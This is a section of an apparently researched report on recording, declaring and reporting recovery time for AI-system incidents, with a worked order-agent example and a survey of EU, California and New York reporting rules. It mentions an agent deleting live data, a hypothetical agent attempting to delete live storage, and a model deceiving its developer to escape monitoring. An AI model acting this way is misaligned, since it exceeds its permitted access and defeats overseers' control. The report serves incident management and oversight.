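Splitting incidents, padding the count with trivial ones and closing incidents early can all lower the average without any dishonesty. Three overlapping faults, like those in Claude Code, can reasonably count as one incident or three, and an automated monitor that opens a ticket for every brief irregularity will produce thousands of trivial incidents. Comparing the average with total hours reveals splitting and padding, because neither reduces the total. Early closure lowers both figures, so to detect it someone has to test the system again after the team has declared it recovered.

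## How should an organisation record and report recovery time?

An organisation should record when each stage of an incident happened, not only how long the incident lasted. Timestamps can be used later to calculate any kind of recovery time, whereas a single figure such as "five hours" can't be converted into a different measure.

### What belongs in the record

*Incident response metrics*, a guide from the incident-management software vendor Rootly, advises teams to store every time in UTC, because a time entered in the wrong zone can shift an interval by hours. It also advises them to use monitoring data to work out afterwards when the harm began, since teams often declare an incident much later.

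An organisation can often place the onset of an AI system's fault only within a range of times. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a fault makes 2% of them harmful, or four an hour. The first harmful action then comes an average of 15 minutes after the fault begins, but about one time in 20 it takes 45 minutes or more. A team that knows only when the first harmful action occurred should also record the earliest plausible onset.

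The record also needs the versions of the model, prompt and tools, because a team can't restore or test a configuration it can't identify. CoSAI says an AI system should log these, along with the documents it retrieved, its raw outputs, and an identifier that links events from the same session. Without the raw outputs, the team can't measure the harm afterwards, because repeating a request may produce a different answer.

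Incident software can alter these records without anyone noticing. In Rootly's product, reopening an incident replaces its start time with the time of reopening. When the refund assistant's failure returned after ten days, the software would have given a duration of 1 hour instead of 241, unless someone looked up the original start in the event history. If a team marks an incident as resolved without first marking it as mitigated, the software uses the same time for both, so containment appears to have taken as long as the final repair. NIST's incident-response guide recommends protecting the integrity of incident records and restricting access to them. For recovery times, that should include keeping the old value whenever someone corrects a timestamp.

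### One incident, filled in

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent can cancel orders, and a new prompt makes it cancel some that customers have only asked about. The shop uses the same violation limit and test as in the refund example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind | Agent damages other systems |
| Severity | Level 2 of 4, by number of customers harmed |
| Versions | Model of 3 March, prompt 41, order tool 2.6 |
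| Onset | Day 1, 09:00, when prompt 41 went live; first wrong cancellation at 09:12 |
| Detection | Day 1, 13:00, through a customer's complaint |
| Containment | Day 1, 13:20, when an engineer revoked the agent's access to orders |
| Service recovery | Day 1, 14:00, after a rollback to prompt 40 |
| Behavioural recovery | Day 1, midnight: 7 violations in 10,000 replayed requests (limit 0.2%, pass mark 12) |
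| Removal of the cause | Day 6, 09:00, with a corrected and tested prompt 42 |
| Repair of the harm | Day 9, 09:00, when the last customer had the order or compensation |
| Exposure | About 17 wrong cancellations |
| Recurrence | None within 30 days |

These timestamps give nine intervals.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Onset to detection | 4 hours |
| Detection to containment | 20 minutes |
| Onset to containment | 4 hours 20 minutes |
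| Containment to service recovery (the outage) | 40 minutes |
| Onset to service recovery | 5 hours |
| Service recovery to behavioural recovery (verification) | 10 hours |
| Onset to behavioural recovery | 15 hours |
| Onset to removal of the cause | 5 days |
| Onset to repair of the harm | 8 days |

The agent took about 867 actions in the 4 hours and 20 minutes before containment. A 2% violation rate implies about 17 violations, but that estimate is only as accurate as the rate. If the 2% came from 10 violations in a sample of 500 actions, the true count could plausibly be from 8 to 32. The shop should read all 867 actions instead, which would take less than an hour at the pace of the earlier grading example. It should also check whether prompt 41 ran anywhere else. NIST calls estimating an incident's magnitude one of the hardest parts of the response, and warns that a superficial search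 can let the incident continue on systems nobody checked.

The containment time remained provisional until midnight because the agent resumed operating at 14:00, before testing was complete. If the rollback had failed, the agent would have made about 40 more wrong cancellations in those ten hours, more than twice as many as it had already made. Keeping it off until midnight would have removed that risk but lengthened the outage from 40 minutes to more than ten hours. Giving it a tenth of the usual traffic would have limited the additional wrong cancellations to about four.

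### Who may declare recovery?

CoSAI's example table of responsibilities makes the incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, but has no row for declaring recovery. It does recommend leadership approval at key recovery stages, and NIST recommends confirming the restoration with the system's owners. *AI incident response plans*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests putting one person or body, such as a chief risk officer or an AI governance committee, in charge of the whole plan.

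People whose performance is judged by recovery time should not declare recovery. A manager with an MTTR target could declare the order agent recovered at 14:00 instead of midnight, cutting the recorded time from 15 hours to 5 without anyone working faster. Even an honest engineer who has just repaired a system will tend to believe that the repair worked. The engineer should therefore propose declaring recovery, and someone with no stake in the recorded time should compare the test result with the limit.

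Independent approval takes time, especially at night, so the record should use the time the system passed the test. Otherwise, if the system passes at midnight and the approver signs at 08:30, the wait adds eight and a half hours to the recovery time. A small company may have no independent engineer, but someone from customer support could approve the recovery, because the approver only has to check that 7 is below 12 and that the team followed the test plan.

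### From records to a report

The report should first define recovery time, for example as "onset to a passed behavioural test". Rootly recommends measuring until the underlying fault is fixed, which would give the order agent a recovery time of five days. That figure is useful for planning engineering work. But the shop's customers could rely on the agent again after 15 hours, so a report for customers should give 15 hours as the recovery time and list the five days separately.

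An annual report from an invented company could look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Kind | Incidents (still open) | Median recovery | 90th percentile | Median time to containment | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misbehaves | 31 (2) | 14 h (8–25) | 61 h (33–120) | 3 h | 4,100 wrong answers |
| Agent damages other systems | 9 (1) | 15 h (6–40) | Too few incidents | 2 h | 160 harmful actions |
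| Attacker uses AI | 3 (0) | Listed one by one | Listed one by one | Listed one by one | 12,400 customer records |

The counts and medians include open incidents, and the medians are estimated with the Kaplan–Meier method. Each row measures exposure in a different unit, so the company shouldn't add the exposure figures together.

The company can calculate a confidence interval for the median without assuming a shape for the distribution. With nine independent incidents, the range from the second-shortest to the second-longest recovery time contains the true median 96% of the time. The company needs at least 29 incidents for the longest recovery time to have at least a 95% chance (1 − 0.9²⁹) of exceeding the true 90th percentile. With fewer, it can't give a reliable upper limit for that percentile.

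Rootly also recommends separate figures for each severity level, but splitting this company's 43 incidents by three kinds and four severity levels would leave an average of fewer than four per group. The company would do better to separate the figures only by kind and describe the most severe incidents individually.

### Drills as a source of data

In a drill, the organisation knows exactly when the fault began because it caused the fault. Someone who won't take part in the response makes a copy of the system and feeds it ordinary requests. At a time the responders don't know, that person switches the copy to a known faulty prompt or model version, or adds a poisoned document to its search index. The responders detect, contain and repair the fault, then test the result, timing each stage as they would in a real incident. Afterwards they reset the copy and repeat the drill.

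The copy must not have credentials for live systems. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the company's live data.

CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises and hands-on drills that practise containment, check recovery procedures and measure response times. It gives no results from such drills. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows who may revoke an agent's access, but it can't measure how long revoking it takes. Xiao and colleagues' experiments with AIR resemble a drill, but software handled the whole response, so the times are little guide to how quickly a team of people would respond.

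Drills are useful for comparisons because they can be repeated. If real recovery times vary as much as in Benninghoff's model, a team needs about 85 incidents before a change and 85 after it to detect a halving of recovery time 95% of the time. Recovery times in repeated drills with the same fault should vary less. If the standard deviation of their logarithms were 0.5 instead of 1.25, about 15 drills before the change and 15 after it would be enough. But people recognise a fault faster the second time, so part of the improvement may be due to memory. Using different faults reduces this effect but makes the times vary more.

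Drills are best at predicting the technical steps. In the order agent's incident, revoking access, rolling back and testing took 11 of the 15 hours, and a drill could have predicted most of that. It couldn't have predicted the four hours before detection, because a test copy has no customers to complain. Drills also leave out delays caused by reluctance to switch off a service that earns money, or by suppliers who don't answer at weekends. They cover only faults that somebody thought of, so real recoveries will usually take longer than drills.

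Drill times belong in a separate table. If the invented company added 20 one-hour drills to its nine agent incidents, its median recovery time would fall from 15 hours to one hour.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The main AI incident-reporting laws set deadlines for telling the authorities, often while recovery is still under way, but none sets a deadline for recovery itself.

Article 73, one of two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). As adopted in 2024, the article gives providers up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

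This duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* links incident reporting to the same grace period, so Article 73 doesn't seem to bind anyone yet.

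Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

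Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which replaces "undue delay" with specific deadlines: 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The count starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion of a link between the model and the harm is enough to require a report.

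California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, the California Legislature's *SB53*, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Under its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger makes it harder for a developer to gain time by delaying a formal finding.

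The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state had a new enforcement unit and that registration for large developers had opened by mid-November. Illinois has also enacted a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

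| Rule | First report due | Clock starts | In force? | Recovery time required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | Awareness of the incident | Apparently not before December 2027 | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Not specified | Yes; enforceable since August 2026 | No |
| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | Yes, for companies that signed it | Only start and end dates |
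| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovery | Yes, since January 2026 | No |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Determination or reasonable belief | From January 2027 | No |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a recovery time. A regulator can calculate a duration in days from an incident's start and end dates, which may be approximate. But the code treats an incident as resolved once the provider has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. It does not require a test showing that the measures worked. Long incidents do stay visible, because providers must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days afterwards.

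The two state laws require the same four items: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The only required date is that of the incident, and developers may amend a report later but don't have to, so the authorities may never learn when the system recovered. California's emergency office must summarise the incidents every year from 2027, and New York's new AI office from 2028, but neither will be able to calculate an MTTR from the required items.

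Few failures will qualify, because both states limit the term to extreme events, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and thereby raises the risk of catastrophe. The order agent's 17 cancellations are far too minor to qualify. If a qualifying incident had the same timestamps, New York's report would be due on day 4, two days before the team removed the cause. A first report should therefore mark unfinished stages as open.

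Neither state penalises slow recovery itself, but both laws allow penalties for a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. New York requires that framework to cover the response to critical safety incidents. A developer that promises a recovery time in its framework could make that time enforceable, which gives developers a reason not to promise one.

### Alternatives to MTTR

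de Vesine and Luck argue that engineers can't simply tell managers to stop measuring incidents and have to offer alternatives. One is the service-level objective, a target for the share of requests that a system handles correctly. The error budget is the number of failures this target allows.

If at least 99.8% of the order agent's actions must follow the rules, its 144,000 actions in a 30-day month can include up to 288 violations. The baseline rate of 0.1% accounts for half of these. Each incident like the one on day 1 adds about 16.5, so the ninth in a month would exceed the limit. Unlike MTTR, this measure includes violations that never become an incident, and a team can't improve it by splitting incidents or closing them early.

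An agent also needs a budget for downtime, which can conflict with the need to stop the agent when it misbehaves. An availability target of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime a month, and the shop used 40 of them by switching off the agent. A manager who watched only availability would have a reason to leave a misbehaving agent running.

Error budgets work badly when one action can do enormous damage. PocketOS lost its data through a single deletion, which would barely change the failure rate across thousands of harmless actions. Error budgets also don't suit attacks, because an attacker's actions have no acceptable failure rate.

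For rare and severe harm, reviews of near misses are more useful. If an agent tries to delete live storage and fails only because its credentials don't allow it, reviewers can find out why it tried and whether other agents face the same barrier. Under the EU code, providers should report patterns they detect that may be connected with a serious incident, including data on near misses. The number of near misses is a poor target, though, because it can rise when the system becomes more dangerous or when staff become more willing to report.

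To help explain why a recovery was slow, a team can record how much coordination it took, including the person-hours spent and the number of teams and companies involved. Rootly also suggests measuring the time from the start of the harm until the right person is working on it. At PocketOS, that time would have been nearly all of the two days. Using fewer people isn't always better, though. For example, graders who work in parallel finish grading a test sooner with the same number of person-hours.

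For a model that often makes small mistakes, an error budget is a better headline figure than MTTR. Recovery time still helps to show which stage of an incident was slow. All of these measures depend on the same records.

### When to publish no average

An organisation with fewer than six incidents of one kind should publish neither a mean nor a median for them. With five incidents, even the range from shortest to longest has only a 94% chance of containing the true median. In an example from Rootly, five incidents lasted 18, 25, 32, 41 and 290 minutes, and the longest almost triples the mean. The company could publish the five durations instead.

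An organisation with 6 to 28 incidents can reasonably report a median with its interval. A mean requires far more incidents. If durations vary as much as in Benninghoff's model, it takes about 380 to bring the standard error down to 10% of the mean. An organisation with fewer can publish its total hours of failure instead of a mean, which describes what happened without implying anything about a typical incident.

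If an organisation changes its definition of recovery during the year, it should calculate separate figures for each definition or use the timestamps to recalculate the earlier figures under the new definition. Including more incidents doesn't correct the inconsistency.

Customers may want an average for comparing suppliers. If two suppliers have had four incidents each, no average can rank them reliably, and a customer would learn more by reading the eight records.
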